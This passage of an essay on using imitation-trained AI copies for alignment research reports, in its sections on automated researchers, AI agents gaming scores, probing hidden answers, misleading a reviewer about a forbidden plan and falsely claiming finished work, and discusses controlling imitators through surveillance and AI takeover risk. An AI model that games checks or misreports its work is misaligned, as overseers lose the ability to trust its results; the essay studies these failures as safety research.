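Speed does nothing for steps that have to wait for something else. A copy may design an experiment in a few minutes, but training the neural network for that experiment might still take a week. If $s$ is the share of research time that nobody can speed up, and the copies do everything else $k$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

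$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}$$

Suppose that 20% of a project's time is waiting that copies can't shorten, and that they do the rest 100 times as fast. A project that used to take 100 weeks would then take 20.8 weeks, with 20 weeks of waiting and 0.8 of a week of work. That is about 4.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast copies would make it only 5 times as fast.

This matters for the max-human level, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrated with five years of work by a superb team. The table shows how long a team of copies running at 100 times human speed would take to do that work, assuming the copies could learn as they went.

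| Share of time nobody can speed up | Overall speed-up | Time to do five years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0-fold | 30 months |
| 20% | 4.8-fold | 12 months |
| 5% | 17-fold | 4 months |
| 1% | 50-fold | 5 weeks |

With a lead of a few months over the nearest US company, the work gets done in time only if the fixed share is about 5% or less. A 12-month lead could almost be enough at 20%. The shares in the table are assumptions, not measurements, and the true share surely varies between kinds of research. Proving a theorem seldom involves waiting, but testing a safety method on a very large model often does. Using more computers to run experiments in parallel can shorten some of the waiting, but it leaves fewer to run copies.

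The closest thing to a measurement comes from research on AI capabilities. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WSOC-TV, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that AI had contributed much of the increase. The estimate doesn't measure the fixed share in alignment research, and the models involved weren't pure imitators, but it suggests that AI labour is already bringing the deadline closer.

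Adding copies has diminishing returns for other reasons. They duplicate each other's work, have to coordinate, and may all need a result that only one of them is working on. One simple assumption is that output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. A thousand copies would then produce about 32 times as much as one copy.

If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a thousand copies would produce about 32 times as much as one researcher, but they would increase the output of a large field by much less. Adding a thousand copies of similar ability to a field of a thousand people would raise its output by only 41%. Raising it 32-fold would take a total of about a million researchers. The square root is also an assumption. With an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5, a thousand researchers would produce 178 times as much as one, and with 0.25, less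 than six times as much.

Copies of one person would probably do worse than an equally large group of different people, because the copies would share her blind spots and might all try the same idea first. Cohen's design, which learns from many households, would help with this.

A developer could also use the same chips for fewer, faster copies. In the earlier illustration, the chips could run 4.5 million copies at human speed or, if the hardware allowed it, 45,000 at 100 times human speed. If the square-root rule holds and the two effects multiply, the larger group does about twice as much work when 20% of the time is fixed, but the faster group does more when only 5% is fixed. The best choice depends on that fixed share, which is another reason to measure it.

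### When fast copies need slow people

The calculations so far assume that the copies can work without human help. In the exchange with Dai, Cohen developed a version that, like his later algorithm, sometimes asks a person to choose. Dai pointed out that an imitator running much faster than people will see and do far more than they could read, so the person it asks for help won't know what it has been working on.

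Cohen answered that she could review recent events, perhaps the last 100 actions, and search the record for whatever started the project. The copies could also keep their work well documented. But he withdrew his suggestion that the copies might learn new skills from a textbook. Dai concluded that even a perfect imitator of this kind would behave like a programmer who forgets everything between actions and has to rely on notes. Cohen agreed but added that a single action could be a large piece of a program.

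Waiting for human help can also remove most of a copy's speed advantage. Suppose a person takes one minute per step, and a copy works 100 times as fast but asks a person for help once every 1,000 steps. If the person needs an hour to read the background and answer, the copy spends 10 minutes working and 60 minutes waiting for every 1,000 steps. A person would take almost 17 hours to do those steps, so the copy is about 14 times as fast rather than 100.

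Running more copies makes this worse. Each copy keeps somebody busy for 60 of every 70 minutes, so 1,000 copies would need about 860 people on duty around the clock. The need for help should fall as the imitator learns, and one answer could serve many copies if they face the same question, but new research keeps producing unfamiliar situations. A developer could regain the speed by freezing the imitator and ending its requests for help, but would lose the protection those requests provide. Byrnes also thinks a frozen imitator can't learn in a lasting way.

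Running fast could also change the copies. At 100 times human speed, a copy experiences ten years in about five weeks, and the people it deals with seem to take about eight minutes to say a five-second sentence. One of Cohen's commenters pointed out that an imitator which can copy itself, think faster on better hardware and never get a hug is in a situation nobody in the training data faced. Cohen replied that this was why he wanted to imitate a household rather than a lone person.

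Wyeth accepts part of this worry in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), which argues that a sufficiently good imitation would amount to a digital copy of the person's mind. He says that running such a copy 10,000 times faster than everything around it could drive it insane, though he expects a competent design to avoid this. One reader said that his own values had changed over ten years, so a much faster copy of him would soon want different things. Wyeth thought this wasn't necessarily bad, since people usually endorse the way their values change, and he still felt protective of his younger self. This offers some reassurance that a copy wouldn't harm the original, but it doesn't guarantee that a group of copies would keep doing the work their developer built them for.

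### War and total surveillance

Using imitators to police the world raises problems that using them for research may not. Dai asked what strategy would let a large number of human-level workers overcome other people's defences, and wasn't convinced that anyone could do this without starting a war they might lose. A government that discovered a private company breaking into its computers and watching its citizens would have good reason to treat this as an attack, even if the company only wanted to prevent an AI disaster.

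Cohen guessed that settling the details would take a few dozen people about a year, but he didn't want to spend that time himself. So the plan doesn't yet explain how the imitators would stop a state that refuses to cooperate. If Yudkowsky's argument against pivotal weak acts is right, we should expect this gap.

Dai also asked why 7 billion imitators capable of taking over the world wouldn't be a catastrophe if their values were slightly inhuman. Cohen thought their operators could keep control, because they decide what each imitator sees and can reward or punish it by controlling what appears to happen to it. He compared this to maintaining power over a vast number of people, which he thought history had shown to be possible.

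Later in the discussion, Cohen said the operators would have total surveillance of the imitators, control the flow of information between them, and be able to make them happy with a little computing time. He called this a "dictator's dream" and meant it as a reason to expect the system to stay under control.

The operators are an equal concern. Dai said that such power structures have not been very robust in the past, and that holding so much power could corrupt the real people at the top. The better Cohen's methods of control work, the less anyone inside the system could do about that corruption. Cohen acknowledged that it is morally dangerous to create simulated people who might experience their lives as imprisonment, and he hoped that choosing the training data carefully could prevent this.

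The case that imitators are safe is weaker here than in a laboratory. Part of that case is that a system with total control over humanity would be a poor imitation of anyone, but in the policing plan the developers deliberately use imitators to help them gain something close to that control. The argument that very few people would want everyone dead still applies, but someone could become a tyrant without wanting that.

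A commenter on Wyeth's plan also worried about smaller operators. If people could keep copies of human minds on private servers, some would abuse them without outsiders knowing. The commenter argued that democracies are stable partly because citizens could rise up against a bad government. Because minds on a server couldn't do this, governments would gradually stop defending them. Wyeth thought it was too early to predict such a world in this much detail and expected people to plan extensively once the technology looked practical.

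Another reader worried that an accurate copy of a cruel or power-hungry person would be dangerous in itself. Wyeth proposed copying more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent copies could band together against the others, as people do now. Critch gives similar reasons for spreading a decisive change across many institutions. Copying more people also makes the plan slower and harder to keep secret, which is a drawback only if the plan depends on surprise.

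After these objections, Dai remained sceptical of Cohen's plan. But he was equally sceptical of every other approach to AI safety at the time, and thought this one might deserve a place in a portfolio of approaches.

### Choosing the weaker system

A careful team has to keep choosing imitation while its rivals make money from something stronger. Wyeth thinks this could work if the safety tax, meaning the performance lost by choosing the safer system, were a constant factor. A system that is a tenth as productive can match its rivals if it has ten times the computing power. He argues that sensible people would trust a copy of themselves more than they trust ChatGPT, so they might give the copies a larger share of the world's computers, which could make up for the lower performance.

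But he suspects that the imitators' disadvantage would grow over time. Human brains are inefficient in many ways and can't rapidly redesign themselves, whereas a rival's AI might help build a better AI, which then helps build the next. A tenfold disadvantage that doubled every six months would be 160-fold after two years, and no realistic share of the world's computers would make up for that.

Wyeth argues in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that a faithful simulation of a person can run faster as hardware improves, so progress in language models wouldn't leave it behind immediately. This is true, but faster hardware also helps the rivals. The copies would keep up with gains from hardware but could still fall behind rivals that use better algorithms.

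One of Wyeth's readers described the competition as a contest between two organisations. The first uses only copies of humans. The second builds minds that can hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, split into several personalities and merge again, and write complex software on the first try. The reader asked which would win. Wyeth listed several ways the first might:

- Regulators could outlaw the second organisation's methods.
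- The copies could learn to improve themselves until the safety tax was close to zero, and a modest head start would then be enough.
- Copies with enhanced intelligence could coordinate better, while corporations lost much of their power.
- A small team of early copies could perform a pivotal act.

He thought the copies themselves could work out which of these to pursue.

None of these involves the first organisation outcompeting the second as it stands. Wyeth makes a similar point about alignment. He writes that using copies to do alignment research perhaps 100 times as fast is a path forward if people can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. If they can't, someone has to find a way for the copies to improve themselves while keeping their values, which he expects to be very hard. The earlier arithmetic supports his view that a pause makes a large difference. If 20% of research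 time is fixed, copies need about a year to do five years of work, and a year is longer than the lead a US company usually has over its nearest competitor.

### Regulating imitators and planners differently

Regulation could give imitators an advantage without halting all AI research. Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators treat imitation learners differently from AI systems that plan over the long term. They think regulators will have to restrict the spread of long-term planners, and they don't want burdensome rules for safer algorithms to delay that. A developer who is allowed to sell an imitator but not a powerful planner has a commercial reason to build the imitator, even though it is weaker.

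In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that developers not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which they consider dangerous, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. They don't think testing is a good enough substitute, because tests of such an agent probably won't reveal its tendency to deceive people and resist their control.

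Both ideas would be hard to put into practice because imitators and planners use the same chips. Restricting those chips would slow down imitators too unless regulators exempted them, and an exemption could become a loophole. A developer could also legally complete most of the training by building an imitator, then turn it into a planner with relatively brief reward training. Regulators would have to control what happens to a model after its imitation training, including what anyone who steals or copies it might do.

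They would also need to see inside the data centres. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a 2026 opinion article in The New Indian Express, compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, where they couldn't. The article points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A data centre training an imitator would also look the same as one training a planner, so a country couldn't rely on satellites to check whether another was keeping to the rules.

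The article also describes a mathematical model, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two developers. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. In the model, this outcome disappears when the laggard comes to expect a greater loss from a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, a developer who switches to imitators would gain more from convincing its rivals that planners are dangerous than from cutting off their chips. Real races have more than two participants, but the laggard's beliefs seem to matter regardless of the number.

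### A six-week delay

The leading companies have recently begun to argue for slowing down, though not for replacing their models with imitators. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Fist and Khan favour preparing now for a slowdown, in ways that would have few downsides if the risks turned out to be smaller than feared.

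*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei called six weeks substantial, given how small the gaps between companies are.

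This is some evidence that a leading company will accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. Anthropic had apparently done so before. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of the company, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. But the article also notes that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training was due to start or when it really begins. The company also kept releasing products on schedule. Replacing reward-trained models with imitators would be a much greater sacrifice, because the company's products would be weaker for as long as the policy lasted.

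The delay probably won't postpone dangerous AI by much, because it affects one stage of training at one company. Even if it did so by the full six weeks, copies running at 100 times human speed would complete only about 29 weeks' worth of ordinary research in that time, assuming 20% of research time can't be shortened.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argue that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. They doubt that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown they describe, so they think it would probably have to be international. They would pause AI research and development as soon as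 possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China were determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

Amodei disagrees, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first reason seems to apply only if the US pauses and China doesn't. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it.

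The AI Futures Project has described one such agreement, in which the US and China pause frontier research for a couple of years. With the 4.8-fold speed-up from the earlier example, copies could do nearly ten years of research in two years, about twice the amount in Hubinger and colleagues' example. Semafor's *View* describes the plan as a bit like a fairy tale, because it needs political leaders to put aside their own interests. Wyeth would welcome a long pause but doubts one is achievable. As computing power gets cheaper, more people can afford to train dangerous systems, so governments would have to watch more and more of them.

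There may also be little time to arrange it. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano, in talks and an interview in late 2026, described a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is realistic but not the most likely outcome, and he advises against any plan that works only if progress is slow or only if it is fast.

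Cohen's proposal also involves a delay, because a developer must record people at work before it can imitate them. When a commenter objected that this would require an enormous amount of observation, Cohen agreed but said people could start now. The recording doesn't depend on a treaty or a lead over rivals, and if a pause came, a team with several years of records could spend the pause running copies instead of collecting data.

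## How much alignment research can AI of about human ability do?

The AI systems that have done alignment research so far are leading language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Developers have trained them on reward as well as on text, so they aren't human imitators. Experiments with them show how much a large supply of cheap research labour can achieve, but give only indirect evidence about what an imitator could do in the same position.

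"About human ability" is a rough description, because models described this way write code far faster than any person but can miss things that a competent researcher would notice, such as a line of work making no progress. People want to automate alignment research anyway because time may be short. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that alignment might need a lot of labour quickly, and that human researchers are slow and few.

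### A problem with a score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems much cleverer than themselves. In a small-scale version of this problem, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, let a small language model stand in for the people and a model about eight times as large stand in for the cleverer system. The small model labels examples, for instance by judging which of two chat replies is better, and it makes many mistakes. The task is to train the larger model on these unreliable labels and still get the performance it would have reached with correct ones. A method's score is the share of the gap that it recovers:

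$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{S-W}{C-W}$$

Here $W$ is the small model's accuracy, $C$ is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $S$ is the larger model's accuracy after training by the new method. If $W$ is 60% and $C$ is 80%, a method that raises $S$ to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. Each copy had its own workspace, could read the others' findings and code, and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. After 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour, including the computing power for their experiments.

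The agents made much less progress when they all started from the same place, because they soon settled on a few similar ideas. Giving each one a different direction, even a vague one, prevented this. A strict sequence of steps, such as planning first and then writing code, made them perform worse. Without one, they often ran a small test of an idea before starting a long experiment.

Wen and colleagues had found these methods using chat data, and not all of the methods worked elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming performance worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect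 they applied the method badly, but also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

Some of those peculiarities amounted to cheating. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the small model's labels. In programming, where the task was to judge whether code was correct, agents ran the code. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted the tricks.

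Anthropic warns that the result doesn't mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. Wen and colleagues chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and most alignment problems don't have one.

### Ten failures and thirty human ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking, and giving in to users who disguise a harmful request. For each, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

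1. Four AI "librarians" read the published research and wrote up each known method as a recipe.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 began work in parallel. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose an idea, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude checked the code. It rejected any method that used the test questions or trained the small model on a stronger model's answers.
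4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see. The agent then started again with an empty context and a file of notes.

This continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests. If the untrained model scores $s_b^0$ on test $b$ and the trained one scores $s_b$, where 1 is perfect, the combined score over $n$ tests is

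$$G=\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n}\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0}\right)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest.

For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The improvements mostly held up in open-ended conversations where another AI invented new situations to provoke the misbehaviour. They also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

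For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a training method. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and Chen and colleagues implemented each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At about $4 an hour each in model use, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, plus the chips for their experiments. One researcher, paid $150 an hour, cost $1,200 for the full eight hours.

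Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' score is also the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods were scored with some random error, the top score would on average be more than two and a half standard errors too high. The open-ended conversations are a fairer check, since nobody used them to choose the winner.

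The human ideas were also a fairly weak baseline. On three of the seven problems, none of these ideas scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

The agents' methods may also have made the model less capable. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the model somewhat worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. In a product, that would be a noticeable loss of usefulness in exchange for safety.

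Chen and colleagues caught and excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. A few cases involved more than one kind of cheating. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues expect that a model more intent on reward could cheat in much worse ways.

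In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set brought the early version's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This is the closest test so far of the hope that each generation of AI can help align the next. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only ten problems that people could already name and measure.

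### How would an imitator do at this?

An imitator could probably do much of the same work. The agents succeeded largely by trying about 150 methods and building on the ones that scored well, as a patient human team with enough chips would. Human ideas also seem to be as good starting points as the agents' own. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from the agents' ideas, and the two groups did about equally well.

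The imitator would presumably write less reliable code, since reward training helps most with programming. But Leike thought that a tenfold performance penalty could be acceptable in alignment research, and even at ten times $4, the imitator would cost only $40 an hour. The penalty would matter more if the imitator failed at some essential step every time, because extra attempts wouldn't help.

The need to learn on the job may be less of an obstacle here than in a new field. Each attempt started with an empty context, a file of notes and the other agents' results, yet the agents kept improving for many hours. Their methods mostly adapted published ones, and on sycophancy 98% of them used versions of one known technique. These results support the view that notes are enough for projects that build on familiar concepts, but they don't test whether an agent could invent unfamiliar ones.

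### Work inside an AI company

Most research tasks have no leaderboard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. From March to October, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

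Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines the figures above with further ones from the same research, reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
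| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

These figures cover AI research in general, and safety is only part of it. They also depend on what researchers choose to give the agents, and that may have changed as the agents improved. Completed tasks also aren't always correct, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions work that seemed finished but that people then had to correct substantially.

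OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. In a separate question about the team's computing power, it was 30%.

But people still choose most of the research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents took on more of almost every kind of research work between January and August but still rarely did high-level planning. According to iXBT, OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the key ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though AI helped carry them out. Some researchers who work on initial training said they had developed ideas with an agent. One thought he was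 still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

### Deciding what to measure

Even if agents can improve almost anything that has a score, somebody still has to choose the score. Anthropic expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing good tests of them. In OpenAI's data, agents' low success rate at building environments suggests that they are weak at designing tests.

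In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this question directly by asking Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to create benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that today's AI research agents would find difficult. The model had ten rounds to revise each benchmark, using the scores of models that attempted it and criticism from AI judges. One run had no human help. In others, a researcher supplied either a single sentence about what to measure or a detailed plan with hand-picked sources. Li and colleagues then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attempt the best version from each run. Low scores mean a benchmark is difficult enough to be useful.

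| Benchmark | Human direction | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Does an author's reply answer a reviewer's criticism? | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Does an author's reply answer a reviewer's criticism? | Detailed plan and sources | 65.9 |
| Can the model avoid proposing ideas that have already failed? | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Can the model avoid proposing ideas that have already failed? | Detailed plan and sources | 84.4 |

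Without help, the agent produced tasks that strong models could already do. In one benchmark, the AI judges found notes that gave away the answers. Other tasks used famous programming errors that the models had probably memorised. Detailed direction helped a lot on one benchmark and modestly on the other.

The comparison is small, with ten tasks per benchmark and only one run without any human help. The detailed plans also came with better source material, so advice can't explain all of the improvement. Still, human direction helped here when the job was to design the tests, whereas in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, human ideas made no difference to agents that already had good tests to work towards. If this pattern holds more widely, a good researcher's sense of what is worth measuring may be the most valuable thing for an imitator to copy.

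### Which research is worth doing?

"Research taste" is a good sense of which projects will work out. Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for poor taste by trying a huge number of ideas, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. This can work when an experiment takes half an hour and has a clear result, but not when each idea takes a team several months to test.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, four to a proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the same researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about both scores. Models had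 to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would get 77%, or 83% by a stricter method that covers only 50 of the pairs. Almost all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did little or no better than guessing. Those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at those tests evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about research.

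With 92 pairs, any model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction. Part of the problem also seems to be that the models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered its question (for example, how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for). Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. A bias like this may be easy to correct.

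An imitator of a good researcher ought to do well on this kind of test, because it is trained to predict what she would prefer. The leading models have never been trained mainly to do that. But giving a model a few examples may not be enough. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier judgements, some models improved and others didn't. The models often relied on shortcuts, such as noticing which techniques a particular researcher liked.

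It is also unclear how good the human judgements are. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In another 23%, they disagreed on a factual prediction, such as how well a technique would work on other models. They had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, and one reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The benchmark also does not show that the preferred proposals would have led to better research, so an AI that copied these judgements perfectly might still have poor research taste.

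*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' ideas with the research that people went on to publish. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The models chose much the same topics and tasks as the human researchers who published papers in 2026, but seldom the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI thought the AI ones trailed the human ones most in their chances of success. They gave the lowest marks to ideas that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly poor ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked.

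This is close to a direct measurement of how well today's models imitate a research community, and they do so only at the level of topics. That matters for Hubinger and colleagues' plan to ask a model to predict what a superb team would discover, because a prediction that the team would work on detecting deception, for example, is of little use without the method the team would try.

Problems with judgement also appear when agents carry out a whole project. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents with thousands of dollars to spend worked for six days on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed and rejected both results.

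The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them based on poor or invented data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of fixing the faults. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

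Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have favoured approaches they had taken themselves. But an accurate imitator of a stubborn, resourceful researcher presumably wouldn't give up on the first day with most of its money left. This kind of persistence is visible in a person's records, so an imitator could learn from them. Whether it could persist for months depends on the unresolved question of continual learning.

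### Safety evidence that is wrong without sabotage

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about flawed research that looks good, since it is harder to reject than research that looks bad. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. Before using a new generation, people need an overall estimate of how likely it is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are entirely well-meaning.

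The argument starts from the claim that alignment research is harder to test than research on AI capabilities. A developer who wants a model to write better code can test its code. Nobody can safely test whether a very powerful model would seize control if it had the chance, so researchers test something else, such as its honesty in staged situations, and then judge what the results imply. Experts disagree about such judgements, and people may be wrong about them in a consistent direction. An AI trained on human approval will learn those errors, and human reviewers won't notice them.

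Other sciences have recovered from this kind of mistake. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the aether, and they eventually gave up the idea when experiments contradicted it. In alignment, people could deploy a system because they mistakenly believe it is safe, and they might discover their mistake too late.

Even if every study is sound on its own terms, people still have to combine them. Suppose that $n$ studies all find nothing wrong with a new system. If it is in fact scheming, each study has a probability $q$ of missing this. The studies also share an assumption, perhaps a theory of how such systems form goals, which has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being false. If it is false, all of them miss the problem. The probability that every study misses a scheming system is then

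$$m=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,q^{\,n}$$

Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing the problem. If they share no assumption, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, all ten will miss it about 10% of the time. Someone might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and know that a safe system would always pass. If all ten studies find nothing, that person should lower the estimate to about 1 in 4,000 in the first case and 1 in 40 in the second. A hundred more studies that rest on the same assumption would hardly change the second figure.

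It is hard to know how large $\varepsilon$ is, because people often don't realise they are making the assumption. Relying on a few key papers simplifies the calculation, but the result then depends on who selects them.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for such judgements. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or split a judgement into smaller parts that people can evaluate. The researchers think neither approach is ready, because nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over without a way to mark the harder task, and existing methods for splitting up a problem don't include a way to recombine parts whose errors are related.

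### Which of these errors would an imitator make?

An accurate imitator wouldn't solve the basic problem, because it would have the same substitutes to test and, at best, the same judgement about what the results mean as the researcher it copies. If most alignment researchers share a false assumption, their imitators will share it too, and so will the people who review the imitators' work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains such errors, but they claim that research by AI agents would contain more errors that people fail to catch. They give several reasons, some of which imitation affects more than others.

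One reason is the pressure to please reviewers, since training on approval removes only the mistakes they notice. There are already signs of this in tasks with clear right answers. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29% of cases that it had finished. In a safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its latest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work.

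A pure imitator has no training of this kind, so it will probably fail to mention obstacles about as often as its demonstrator would. I think this is the strongest reason to want imitators for alignment research. People exaggerate their results, especially when they want to publish, but a developer can choose to copy candid researchers and record their private notes as well as their papers.

The advantage is easy to lose by selecting among many drafts. Suppose one in every hundred of an imitator's drafts contains a flaw that makes it unusually convincing. A user who reads one draft will probably never see such a flaw. If she asks for a hundred drafts and keeps the most convincing, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed in this way, and if one is, she will tend to keep it. Her selection recreates the pressure to please reviewers, even though the imitator hasn't changed.

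AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. An accurate imitator of people should avoid most of these mistakes, but an inaccurate one will make strange errors of its own. Leading models match people poorly in psychology experiments, which suggests that accurate imitation isn't easy. The imitator's errors are likely to be strangest in situations missing from its records, such as running at 100 times human speed with a year's worth of notes that it doesn't remember writing.

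Related errors are a more serious problem for imitators, because the plan is to run so many copies. If the errors in $n$ judgements all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as reliable as this number of independent judgements:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

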